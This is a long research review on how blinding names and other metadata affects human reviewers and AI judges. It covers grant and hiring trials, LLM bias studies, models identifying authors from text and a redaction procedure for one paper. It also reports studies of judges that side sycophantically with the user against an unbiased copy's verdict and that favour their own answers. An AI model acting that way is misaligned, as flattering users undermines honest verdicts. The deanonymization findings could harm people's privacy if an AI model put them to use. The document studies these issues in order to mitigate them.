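This is better evidence for blinding than it may seem, because Cosyne's reviewers read only an abstract and a two-page summary. In the prestige model above, names should help most when reviewers have so little to read. But even then, using names perfectly improved the model's average accepted paper by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which Uchida's trial couldn't have detected. Cosyne also accepted about 60% of submissions, so many papers would have got in either way. The trial therefore rules out a large loss of quality from blinding,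 but not a small one.

*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* also found, at a conference with 530 submissions, that single-blind and double-blind scores predicted later publication about equally well. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both methods. Some of that difference was noise, since two groups of blinded reviewers would also pick different papers.

### Grant applications and the racial gap

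The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds Black scientists' applications much less often than white scientists'. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (2021), Nakamura, Mann and colleagues tested whether hiding applicants' identities would narrow the gap. They took 1,200 applications that NIH had already reviewed: 400 from Black scientists, 400 from white scientists with similar earlier scores and career stages, and a random sample of 400 from white scientists. Three new reviewers scored each original, and three others scored a copy without names, institutions or other identifying details.

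The scores run from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

| Applicants | Original | Redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White, random sample | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Redaction cut the racial gap by about half in both comparisons, but only because white applicants' scores got worse while Black applicants' scores barely moved. The narrowing was not statistically significant in the main test, which used the matched applications (p = 0.17), but it was significant in the random sample. The trial had only a 70% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and the gap between the matched groups narrowed by about 0.1, so the trial was probably too small for the main test to detect the change reliably.

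Redaction was also imperfect. Reviewers correctly named the applicant or research group in 22% of the redacted reviews, though leaving those reviews out hardly changed the results. They identified Black applicants as Black 28% of the time, down from 58% with the unredacted applications. Overall, 70% of their guesses about race were right, but always guessing "white" would have been right about two thirds of the time. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* argues that such leaks will continue because applicants work in narrow fields and cite their own work.

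Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations for why the white applicants' scores got worse. White applicants may have benefited more from halo effects, since they are more likely to have well-known names and institutions behind them. Alternatively, redaction may have damaged the applications themselves. For example, a leader in some technique might leave out details of the method, expecting reviewers to recognize the name, and the redacted application would then look incomplete. If the halo explanation is right, blinding would permanently reduce an unfair advantage, but if redaction damaged the applications, the effect would fade once applicants learned to write for reviewers who don't know who they are.

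NIH's criteria also told reviewers to consider the investigators and their research environment, which is hard to do with the names and institutions removed. An operator who blinds an AI judge could easily make the same mistake by removing a field but keeping a rubric criterion that depends on it.

Redacting one application took 2 to 8 hours, and checking it took another 2 to 4. NIH receives about 55,000 research applications a year (Taffe, 2021, *Blinding peer review*), so redacting and checking them all would take at least 220,000 hours.

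### Anonymous CVs

In France, anonymizing CVs hurt the minority applicants it was meant to help. From 2009 to 2011, the public employment service randomly sent firms either ordinary CVs or versions without the name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age and family details. J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* reports that 1,005 firms took part, 62% of those invited. Firms interviewed minority candidates 2.4 percentage points less often than other candidates when the CVs were ordinary, and 13 points less often when they were anonymous. Anonymous CVs also widened the gap in hiring by 3.7 points.

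The Connexion's news article *Anonymous CVs don't work* reports that, in the trial's early results, minority candidates' chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22, while other candidates' chance rose from one in eight to one in six.

Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015), give a two-part explanation for the result. Participation was voluntary, and the firms that took part were already more favorable to minority candidates than those that declined. These firms also gave gaps in work history less weight for minority candidates, perhaps because they knew that such candidates have more trouble finding steady work. An anonymous CV still showed the gaps but hid the minority status that had led firms to excuse them.

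We can therefore learn little from the trial about firms that discriminate against minorities, because many of them probably did not take part. A compulsory policy might have had a different effect, but the government abandoned the idea in 2015. When the City of Helsinki required anonymous hiring for some job titles, it hired more applicants with foreign names, and *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* found no effect on wages or on how long people stayed in the job. Once the city let managers opt in, their choices mattered there too.

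Blinding can also change who applies. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) found that in a simulated job market, candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for a coding task were more likely to apply when the process hid their gender and age. After Helsinki announced its policy, more women applied, but not more people with foreign-sounding names. A trial that only rescores existing applications, like the one at NIH, can't detect these effects.

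### A random first vote

Ratings on a website are social metadata, and people can influence each other through them without knowing who voted. For *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran an experiment on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Some comments started with an extra upvote, some started with a downvote, and the rest served as a comparison.

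A fake positive vote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. A fake negative vote had no lasting effect, because other readers corrected it. By contrast, most of the AI judges that saw random failing scores in the anchoring experiment above marked the work down. The settings are too different to compare directly, but resisting unfair criticism would be useful in a judge, and most of those models did not do it.

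Part of the effect on the site came from turnout, since a manipulated vote of either kind led more people to vote, and voters there tended to vote comments up. An AI judge returns a verdict whenever someone prompts it, so turnout can't explain its response to a visible score.

Herding is probably weaker when people have other ways to learn about quality. *Culling the herd* (2016), which tested likes in a video-on-demand service, tentatively gives this as the reason the service's customers were less easily swayed than people in earlier studies.

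### Blinding a person and blinding a model

Blinding a person is difficult because nobody controls what that person already knows. A reviewer may have read an earlier draft or heard the author give a talk. *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* describes a randomized trial at a medical journal in which blinding worked for only 73% of reviewers. Reviews of the blinded manuscripts were slightly better, averaging 3.5 out of 5 for quality compared with 3.1.

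An operator can control an AI judge's entire prompt and, if the judge has no web access, everything it reads during the task, so it's easier to know what the judge has just seen than it is with a human reviewer. But the model was trained on much of the published record, and it's harder to know what it will remember. A human reviewer might recognize a few dozen colleagues in one field, while a model could in principle recognize authors in every field it judges.

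A model is also easier to test because it keeps no memory of an earlier run. Human reviewers can't forget a name once they have seen it, so the human trials needed separate groups of reviewers, and disagreement between reviewers obscured the results.

A trial with human reviewers can need many more papers than the same trial with a model. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a name adds the same amount to every paper's score. To measure that amount with a standard error of 0.05, using one blind and one informed reviewer per paper, we need 2(1 − *r*)/0.05² papers, where *r* is the correlation between two reviewers of the same paper. With the correlation of 0.38 that Tomkins and colleagues found, that is about 500 papers. If a model's scores for the same paper vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.3, the trial needs about 70.

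The operator of an AI judge can also make a test prompt look exactly like an ordinary one. Nakamura's reviewers, by contrast, knew they were in a study of anonymization, and some may have given higher scores to applicants they believed to be Black to avoid seeming prejudiced.

An AI judge can't turn down a novice's paper or volunteer for a blinding program, as human reviewers can. So there is no self-selection of milder reviewers, which partly made up for the penalty on Inoua's name. Applicants, though, may still write differently or decide not to apply because of what they expect the judge to see.

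When many people review, each person's quirks affect only a few papers, about ten per reviewer at Cosyne. But when one model judges everything, any tendency it has affects every paper, and an author who resubmits to another venue may be judged by the same model again. People share biases too, as the results for famous authors suggest, but to different degrees. However, an operator who finds a problem in a single model can fix it for all papers at once.

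Checking later whether the selected papers were good is harder when the judge is a model. Uchida could wait five years because the reviewers in 2019 couldn't know which papers would succeed. If a current model scored those papers, its training data might include information about which ones became well known, and its blind scores would then seem to predict citations that were already reflected in that data. A fair test would need papers written after the model's training data ends, followed by a long wait for citations.

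The French trial is a reason to check how a judge uses a field before removing it, since the judge may be using it in some authors' favor. A metadata ablation would show this by comparing the judge's scores for the same work with and without the field, separately for each group of authors. The French researchers couldn't run this test on the thousand firms in their trial, because recruiters can't forget CVs they have already read.

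## Tests of hiding metadata and of asking the judge to ignore it

An operator who doesn't want a field to affect verdicts can delete it before the judge reads the prompt. Telling the judge to ignore the field is easier, since it takes one extra line and no editing. A newer idea is to leave the field in but let the judge consult a copy of itself that hasn't seen the field.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured how close the second and third methods come to the first. They hid race, gender and which side of a dispute the user was on. They didn't test prestige, so their results are only indirect evidence about author names or citation counts.

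### Distance from the blind answer

Christian and Mazor used 65 short scenarios that each called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, for a total of 520 prompts. A ninth version left out race and gender and used "they" throughout.

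The scenarios came from an older dataset, for which a language model had written each variant separately. In 91% of the groups that should have differed only by race, the wording differed in other ways too. Christian and Mazor therefore rebuilt each scenario as a template with slots for race, gender and pronouns. Anyone who asks a model to write the versions for a label-swap test could run into the same problem.

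GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B answered each prompt with one word. The response was the log odds of a yes,

*response = log(P(yes) / P(no))*

and the distance was the average absolute difference between the response to a prompt and the response to the blind version of the same scenario. A model that truly ignored race and gender would have a distance of about zero.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
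|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| "Do not discriminate based on race or gender" | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| A question about what the model would have decided without knowing them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| The full scenario, then a redacted one to consider on its own | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. Asking the model to imagine not knowing moved them furthest, more than doubling the distance for GPT-4.1. Even a correctly redacted scenario didn't help while the original was still in the conversation.

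A distance of 3.85 is large if the blind model gives a 50% chance of a yes, since it can raise that to 98%. But if the blind model already gives 99%, the same distance can raise it only to 99.98%, which changes nothing in practice. So the table ranks the methods but doesn't show how many people would have got a different decision.

Some of the added distance may also come from the wording of the prompts rather than from race or gender. The blind prompts apparently didn't contain the extra instructions, and any change of wording can move a model's probabilities. Adding the same instructions to the blind prompts would have separated the two effects. The distance is still a problem for an operator who has promised a blind verdict, whatever its source.

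### Smaller group gaps and larger individual errors

By default, both models favored Black people on average, and Qwen also favored women. The same instructions shrank most of these gaps, although Qwen's preference for women persisted or grew under two of the three. With the redacted scenario, neither model showed a detectable gap by race or gender.

The gaps between groups can shrink while individual decisions move further from the blind ones if the instruction shifts everyone's responses in the same direction. Suppose the blind response to a loan application is 0, and the default response is 1 for a man and 3 for a woman. The gap between them is 2, and their average distance from the blind response is also 2. If the instruction changes the responses to 5 and 5.5, the gap falls to 0.5 but the average distance rises to 5.25. Something like this did happen, as both models became more inclined,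 on average, to answer yes when told to ignore race and gender.

Opposite errors in different scenarios can also cancel out, as opposite label effects can in a net shift. In the scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favored men by 0.67 without an instruction, but favored women by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing.

If an AI judge's scores shift by the same amount for every paper, the ranking stays the same, but decisions based on a fixed cutoff can change. Errors that vary from paper to paper can change the ranking too. An auditor who measures only the average bonus for famous authors could therefore approve an instruction that makes individual verdicts worse.

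We don't know whether the same thing would happen with prestige. Developers have probably trained models to be careful about race and gender, which could make them overcorrect when a prompt mentions either, and models may not do this for universities. The warning against earlier scores helped with compliance labels but not with a summary, which also suggests that the effect of an instruction depends on the task.

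### Consulting a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor then gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns its answer. The copy receives only that prompt, so a model can leave a fact out of it to see what it would have said without that fact.

The models didn't use the tool often. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 called it for 24% of prompts and Qwen for 30%. When asked what they would have decided without knowing them, GPT-4.1 called it for 35% and Qwen for 8%. When told not to discriminate, neither model called it for more than 1%.

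Their redactions were also incomplete. GPT-4.1 never explicitly told the copy the person's race or gender, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of calls under the first of these instructions and 18% under the second. Qwen left them in 78% and 65% of calls, and sometimes stated the race or gender outright. Some calls omitted the question the copy was supposed to answer.

In the main test, the experimenters therefore supplied a correct redaction and the copy's answer themselves. Both models mostly followed the copy. Under all three instructions, their answers were closer to the blind answer than their default answers were, and no significant race or gender gap remained.

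This was the only method that worked with the field still in the prompt. But an operator who has a correct redaction can send it to the judge and use that answer, which costs less and rules out an override. The copy is more useful when the main model can't avoid knowing the fact, such as when a user has told a chatbot which side of an argument is theirs.

### When the judge overrides its copy

The second experiment tested this situation with 60 disputes, such as two roommates who disagree about cleaning. Every prompt contained both people's accounts in full, one labeled "my side" and the other "their side". Christian and Mazor swapped the labels and the order independently, which gave 240 prompts, and asked the model which side it would take.

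Moving the "my side" label from one account to the other shifted GPT-4.1's answer towards the user by 9.34 on average, on the same log-odds scale, and Qwen's by 16.10. Instructions hardly helped Qwen, whose shift stayed above 11, but they helped GPT-4.1 more. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced its shift to between 2.5 and 6.6. Telling it not to be sycophantic overcorrected, shifting its answer against the user by 5.94.

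The blinded copies read about "Person D" and "Person Q" instead. GPT-4.1 followed its copy's verdict 79% of the time and Qwen 85% of the time, which left much less bias than any instruction alone. But GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when it sided with the user and 76% when it sided against the user. Qwen showed a similar gap, with rates of 94% and 89%, although these don't fit its overall rate of 85%. For each model, the gap was not significant under one of the three instructions.

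Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they were given the unbiased answer and rejected it. A gap of 5 to 7 points may not support that conclusion. The user's label was still in the prompt, and a model could give it some weight alongside the copy's verdict without intending to be sycophantic. The overrides are useful evidence either way, because each one appears in the log as a disagreement that an auditor can count.

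### When deleting the label is enough

If a label is the only sign of who wrote something, deleting it works very well. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied debates in which a model answers a question, reads another model's answer, and then answers again. The usual prompt tells the model which of the earlier answers was its own. When the two answers differ, conformity is the probability that the model switches to the other's answer, and obstinacy is the probability that it keeps its own. In their model of the debate, the difference is

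*conformity − obstinacy = [(bₚ − bₛ) + (wₚ − wₛ)] / T*

where *bₚ* and *bₛ* are the strength of the model's belief in the peer's answer and in its own, *wₚ* and *wₛ* are the extra weights it gives to the labels "peer" and "self", and *T* is a total that turns these into probabilities. Without labels, the two weights must be equal.

For Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, deleting the labels reduced the difference from 0.608 to 0.024. That is close to the zero we should expect, because the debaters were copies of the same model, so neither gave better answers on average and nothing in the writing revealed which debater wrote which answer. A research paper usually contains many more clues to who wrote it.

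### How often models recognize an author

A judge might identify a paper's author from self-citations, the writing style, or a topic that few people work on. Its training data might also include an earlier version of the paper. That is how GPT-4o-mini could name who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* articles that Howell and colleagues used. The articles came out after its training data ended, but that data already included their titles and authors' names from preprints and press coverage.

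Current models can sometimes identify the author of a text they have never seen. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. One of the study's sources was 15,136 peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so no model could have memorized who wrote them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 55% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 49%, Gemini 4 Argon 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, 5%.

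For papers, naming any coauthor counted as a success. Fable 5.2 succeeded on 46% of 120 language-processing papers, all posted after its training data ended. The sample was small, and researchers in this field write a lot online, so the rate could be much lower elsewhere.

Self-citations help a judge identify authors, but most of the papers for which Opus 5.5 named an author had none. It named an author for 61% of the 18 papers that cited their authors' own work and 30% of the other 102. Removing the self-citations might not lower the 61% to 30%, because researchers who cite themselves may also be better known.

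A second test measured how much a paper's topic reveals about who wrote it. For 34 papers, Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers working on the problem. Given five keywords, it named an actual author for 12% of the papers, and given the title and abstract, it did so for 53%. When it read the full text and guessed who wrote it, it was right for 76%. The largest single clue may therefore be the topic, which an operator would do the most harm by removing.

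In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) used an easier task with older models. They showed Qwen2.5-72B a title, an abstract and five possible authors from the same area, one of whom was the real last author. The model ranked the right person first 42% of the time, and 69% of the time when the four wrong candidates were random researchers from other fields. This difference again suggests that the model relied mostly on topic.

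The model did about twice as well as random guessing, which is a safer comparison than the human score Gloire and Mitra emphasize. Their 20 human researchers scored only 11%, while guessing would score 20%, and the humans' second, third and fourth choices were also worse than chance. This suggests a problem with the human test, such as how participants filled in their confidence scores.

Gloire and Mitra found that the model did about equally well with the most senior and most junior authors, but Desai and colleagues found that recognition depended heavily on how familiar the model was with the person. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and of none by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. The results probably differ because Gloire and Mitra gave the model a list of candidates. A model can match a junior researcher's name to a topic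 when the name is on the list, but it can't produce a name it barely knows.

An AI judge normally has no such list, so deletion will tend to hide obscure authors better than famous ones. That makes deletion less useful against the strongest bias the audits found, the bonus for leading researchers. If a judge recognized 76% of these researchers despite the deletion and favored them as much as if their names were printed, blinding would remove only about a quarter of their bonus.

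It is unclear whether judges react in that way. Desai and colleagues asked for authors' names but not for scores. A model that can name an author when asked may not infer authorship at all while checking a proof.

### Partial recognition and web search

A judge can learn something about an author's status without identifying the author. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It couldn't name friends of hers who had published little, but when given one friend's chat messages, it guessed two other members of the same chat group, including Piper. A judge could similarly trace a paper to a famous laboratory without knowing which member wrote it.

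In the LessWrong discussion *claude knows who you are*, some minor bloggers report that Opus 4.7 identified them from new text. Another writer counted four successes and four failures, and thought the successes looked more like guesses from the topic than from style.

Web access makes recognition easier, even when a search doesn't turn up a public copy of the paper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) gave a search agent information from partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists about their work. They judge that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly, though they couldn't fully verify the matches. In their other experiments, a search cost $1 to $4 per person.

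### Rewriting the text

Writing style can give an author away, so Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text in a less identifiable style while keeping its meaning. For a set of private peer reviews, this lowered the share of writers that Opus 5.5 and Argon named from about 41% to 15%. For papers, Opus 5.5's rate fell only from 35% to 31%. The rewrite keeps a paper's methods and results, which seem to be enough to identify who wrote it.

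Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether rewriting answers reduces a judge's preference for its own. Judges compared a right and a wrong answer to a question about a long passage. When the wrong answer was its own, GPT-OSS 20B chose the right one only 28.3% of the time. This rose to 31.4% after another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Three other judges improved by 3 to 7 percentage points.

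Thirty annotators compared 500 answers before and after this small edit and found no difference in quality. The change in overall accuracy ranged from −2.8 to +5.4 points across nine judges, and accuracy rose for six of them.

A more thorough rewrite had the opposite effect. When each judge paraphrased the competing answer, so that both answers were in its own style, it recognized its own answer more often and preferred it more often, even when that answer was wrong. Mahbub and Feng argue that this happened because the judges could still tell which answer they agreed with. If so, some of the apparent favoritism came from judges repeating the mistakes in their own answers when they judged, which hiding the author can't fix.

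*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) supports this reading. Its correction, based on how judges treated answers by reference models, reduced the measured self-preference of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems from 46.6% to 18.9%, and that of Llama-3.3-70B from 29.4% to 4.4%.

Rewriting can also damage the work. Mahbub and Feng asked a model to restyle computer programs without changing what they did, but 2% of the new versions gave different output. They could find and discard those by running the programs, but no equivalent test can show whether a paragraph of statistical reasoning has changed in meaning. Rewriting a full paper therefore adds little anonymity and carries a real risk of introducing errors, so it seems better to change only specific passages.

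### Redacting one paper

An operator could prepare the paper on hospital admissions as follows. The original stays in a separate folder that the judge can't open.

| In the original | In the judge's copy |
|---|---|
| Elena Marsh, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Deleted |
| File name "Marsh_MIT_final.pdf" and the author field in the file's properties | "Paper 014" and an empty field |
| Citation counts, shares and earlier verdicts | Deleted |
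| Acknowledgments | Deleted |
| The funder's name | "The funder sells forecasting software and had no role in the analysis." |
| The hospitals' names | "Hospital A" and "Hospital B" |
| "As we showed in our earlier paper (Marsh, 2024)" | "As Marsh (2024) showed" |
| A link to code on Marsh's own page | An anonymous copy of the code |

Changing a self-citation to the third person is better than deleting it, because the judge may need the earlier paper to decide what is new. If the earlier paper is unpublished, the operator can attach an anonymous copy of the relevant part. If a large share of the references are to Marsh, the judge can identify her from the list. The operator could then replace the author names in every reference with numbers, but this would make the references harder to check.

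Next, someone should compare the two versions. A program can list every number, equation and table entry that appears in only one of them. A person still has to read the edited sentences, because a careless replacement for "our method" can attribute the method to someone else.

The recognition probe comes last. In a new session, the operator gives the redacted paper to the same model that will judge it and asks who it thinks the authors are, where they work, and how confident it is. The session has to be separate because the question would otherwise make the judge think about who wrote the paper. The model should also have the same tools as the judge and at least as much reasoning effort. Raising the effort from low to maximum increased Fable 5.2's success rate from 8% to 38% with Reddit users it knew only slightly.

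A single failed guess is weak evidence that a model can't recognize Marsh. A model that names her in 30% of attempts still has a 17% chance of missing her five times in a row. Twenty failures in a row are much better evidence, since they make any rate above about 14% unlikely. The operator should leave refusals out of the count, because a model that refuses may still have recognized her.

Asking the model whether it has heard of Elena Marsh would be quicker, but the answer is less reliable for one person than for a group. In Desai and colleagues' study, models' self-reported familiarity predicted fairly well which groups of writers they could identify. However, Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, found that a model's answer depends more on how well known such a person is likely to be than on what the model can recall. On average, 40% of the 36 models they tested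 could state a specific fact about a working researcher. An operator could use the question to pick out papers that need more probing, but not to clear a paper.

### When the probe succeeds

If the model names Marsh, the operator can look for the cause by repeating the probe with only the title and abstract, only the references, or the text without its references. The model's explanation is less reliable evidence. Piper found that chatbots often gave absurd reasons for naming her. Desai and colleagues found that about 96% of the checkable claims in such explanations were true, but a true claim about an author may not be why the model named them.

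If a model can recognize a paper from its title and abstract alone, it may remember a preprint. Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts, then reran the probe to check whether it now failed. Such edits should be limited, because each one can change the meaning, and a probe repeated often enough may fail by chance.

When the clue is the research question, the data or the method, the operator should stop editing, because removing it would leave the judge with a different paper. If the judge has web access, the operator can turn it off and supply a fixed set of related papers instead. The operator could also use a model that fails the probe, provided it reads well enough. The open model that named only 5% of the ICML reviewers might be easier to blind, but it may also be worse at finding errors.

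If no suitable model fails the probe, the operator should record the verdict as unblinded. In any later metadata ablation, if the judge recognizes Marsh with or without her name on the paper, the name may appear to have no effect even though knowing who she is raised both scores. A confident wrong guess is also worth recording, since a judge that mistakes Marsh for a more famous researcher may score her paper higher because of that person's reputation.

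## Tests of consistency checks, training and two-stage judging

An operator can't always delete a field, and deletion does little if the judge recognizes the author anyway. The operator can instead measure how far the field moves verdicts, correct the verdicts afterwards, train the judge to react less to the field, or show it only after the judge has given a verdict. Like deletion, most of these methods risk making the judge ignore informative labels as well as misleading ones.

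### A consistency check on 200 pairs

In an invented example, an AI judge picks the better of two summaries in each of 200 pairs. In one run, the prompt attributes summary A to a leading university and summary B to a little-known one. A second run swaps the two labels and keeps everything else the same, including the order of the summaries. The judge picks the same summary in both runs for 160 pairs. It picks whichever summary has the prestigious label for 32 pairs, and whichever has the little-known label for the other 8.

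The gross shift is 40/200, or 20%, and the net shift is (32 − 8)/200, or 12%. If the label had no effect, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 32 to 8 would be about 0.0002 by a sign test, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The size of the effect is less certain, since the 95% interval for the net shift runs from about 6% to 18%. Narrowing it to 2 percentage points on either side would take about 1,800 pairs.

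Some of the 40 changes would have happened even if the labels had stayed the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that AI judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time on identical prompts at temperature 1.0. At that rate, rerunning 200 pairs unchanged would change about 28 verdicts. If the rerun changes 16 in our example, roughly 24 changes can be attributed to the label. The sign test doesn't need this correction, because random changes are no more likely to go toward prestige than away from it, but the gross shift is hard to interpret without it.

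At temperature zero, repeating the same prompt may produce almost no variation, but a trivial edit can still change a close decision. *Jagged Judges* (2026) therefore uses ten identical runs and another ten that each add a different random 64-character string to the prompt. For a prestige label, swapping the names of two equally obscure universities would be an even closer control.

Keeping the summaries in a fixed order can also hide a useless judge. If a judge always picks the first summary, swapping only the labels never changes its verdict, so its gross and net shifts are zero. Its verdict shift rate, as *The Judge Who Never Admits* calculates it, is also zero. Testing both label assignments in both orders takes four runs and reveals that the judge is choosing by position.

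| Order | Prestigious label on | An always-first judge picks | A label-following judge picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | A | A |
| A, B | B | A | B |
| B, A | A | B | A |
| B, A | B | B | B |

Repeating the same prompt wouldn't help, because in *The Coin Flip Judge?* the preference for the first position survived averaging over repeats.

The operator should also report the direction of the changes. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, an authority cue on the better answer changed 26 to 35 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance for the five judges from 2026, compared with 14 for GPT-4o. If the newer judges had picked the better answer in nearly all pairs without the cue, most of these changes must have gone against the answer with the cue. Reporting only the gross shift would then suggest that these judges favored answers with an authority cue, when they actually penalized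 them.

### Why a consistent judge can be wrong

A judge that always picks the longer summary passes every test in the table above, because it ignores both labels and order. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured how seven judges handled small edits that changed either only a text's style or what it claimed, with human annotators deciding which way the verdict should move. The judges scored 0.945 out of 1 for ignoring the style edits, but only 0.319 for responding correctly to the changed claims. They responded when an edit broadened a claim, but largely failed to when it made a claim more definite.

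A consistency check should therefore include some pairs in which one summary contains a planted error. Agreement with human votes is a weaker substitute, because in the same study, simple models using only a text's surface form reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' chatbot benchmark.

### Averaging over labels

An operator who has run both label assignments can average them at no extra cost. Suppose the judge's log odds of picking summary A are *q + b* when A has the prestigious label and *q − b* when B has it. Here *q* is the preference that comes from the texts and *b* is the pull of the label. The average is

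*[(q + b) + (q − b)] / 2 = q*

Averaging probabilities works almost as well. If *q* is 0.4, a judge that ignores the label picks A 60% of the time. If *b* is 2, the judge picks A 92% of the time when A has the prestigious label and 17% of the time when B has it. The mean is 54%, which understates the preference for A. But the mean stays above 50% for any *b*, so the right summary still wins.

When each run gives only a verdict, averaging produces ties in the 40 pairs where the verdict changed, and the operator needs more runs or the model's probabilities to break those ties.

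The method also assumes that the label shifts the rating equally in both directions. This assumption fails if the shift depends on the content, as it did in DeepSeek's ratings of statements attributed to Chinese people. Averaging also discards an informative label as completely as deleting it would, because the average is the same whichever label is true.

When a judge scores one paper at a time, no competing paper carries the opposite label. Suppose the judge gives a paper 6.0 with no affiliation, 6.4 with a famous university and 6.2 with an obscure one. Averaging the two labelled scores gives 6.3 rather than the unlabelled 6.0, because both affiliations raise the score, as they did in Howell and colleagues' audit.

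Deleting the affiliation is simpler and takes one call. If the prompt has to contain an author, or if a blank field distorts the judge's scores, the operator can average over several substitute names. Several are better than two because any one name may have associations. Every paper should get the same set, so that the names add roughly the same amount to each score. The operator still has to reset any fixed cutoff.

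### Recalibrating the judge

Recalibration could preserve the useful information in a label. A judge is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within many overlapping groups, such as all pairs in which only one author is famous. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) introduces a method that adjusts a judge's confidence afterwards to bring it closer to multicalibration. On pairwise preference benchmarks, the method reduced calibration errors in both prespecified and unspecified groups and improved the judge's predictions.

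If papers by famous authors are somewhat better, such a method could in principle remove the judge's exaggeration of the difference and leave the real difference in place. This is the right correction when *L* in the prestige model is too high. But the operator needs past cases with known outcomes, and if the "right" verdicts come from people who overrate famous authors, the recalibrated judge will overrate them too.

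### Evidence before preference

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested a protocol called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, quoting the passages that support each note. It can't edit the notes afterwards. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes, and the combined scores determine the verdict.

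Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, but the labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older program that extracts sentences from the source. In one condition, the judge gave a verdict with the labels reversed, then saw the correct labels and could revise it. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed.

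| Judge | Direct verdict | Told to consider the four criteria | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85 | 80 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 80 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 76 | 76 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 82 | 18 |
| Zephyr-7B | 82 | 80 | 15 |

Much of the improvement probably comes from ties. Without labels, judges using Proof-Before-Preference called 82% to 94% of the pairs a tie, while judges giving a direct verdict never did, though their prompt allowed it. A tie was usually the right answer, since two human annotators called 94 and 92 of 100 sampled pairs a tie. But a judge that called every pair a tie would also never change its verdict. The study doesn't establish whether judges using the protocol still pick the better summary when there is one.

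The direct verdicts are also hard to explain as a preference for one label. Mistral picked summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs, both when the labels were correct and when they were reversed. The other four judges also favored summary 1 both times. This looks more like a preference for whichever summary comes first when the prompt contains labels, although Tapwal and colleagues say they randomized the order.

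Adding labels had a large effect on the judges that considered the four criteria without locked notes. Gemma called 840 pairs a tie without labels, 215 with correct labels and 210 with reversed ones. A swap test would have missed this, because Gemma picked summary 1 almost equally often under both sets of labels (680 and 683 times).

The labels in these tests contained no useful information, so the results can't show whether the protocol would suppress useful information in a label. Its design suggests that it would, because the judge's notes may quote only the source document and the summaries. A fact such as a retraction can't affect the scores unless the operator adds the retraction notice to those documents.

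### A second model that looks for bias

A separate model can check a judge's verdicts without changing the judge. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained a detector that reads the question, the answers and the verdict, then writes an analysis of whether the verdict is biased. If it flags bias, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. The training examples covered four biases, including deference to a majority.

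In the majority test, a line in the prompt stated that 90% of people preferred one of two answers, always the worse one. An 8-billion-parameter detector raised the accuracy of eight judges by 9.9 points on average. For Llama-3.1-70B, the detector raised accuracy from 65.6% to 71.0%, while an instruction to avoid the bias raised it only to 66.4%.

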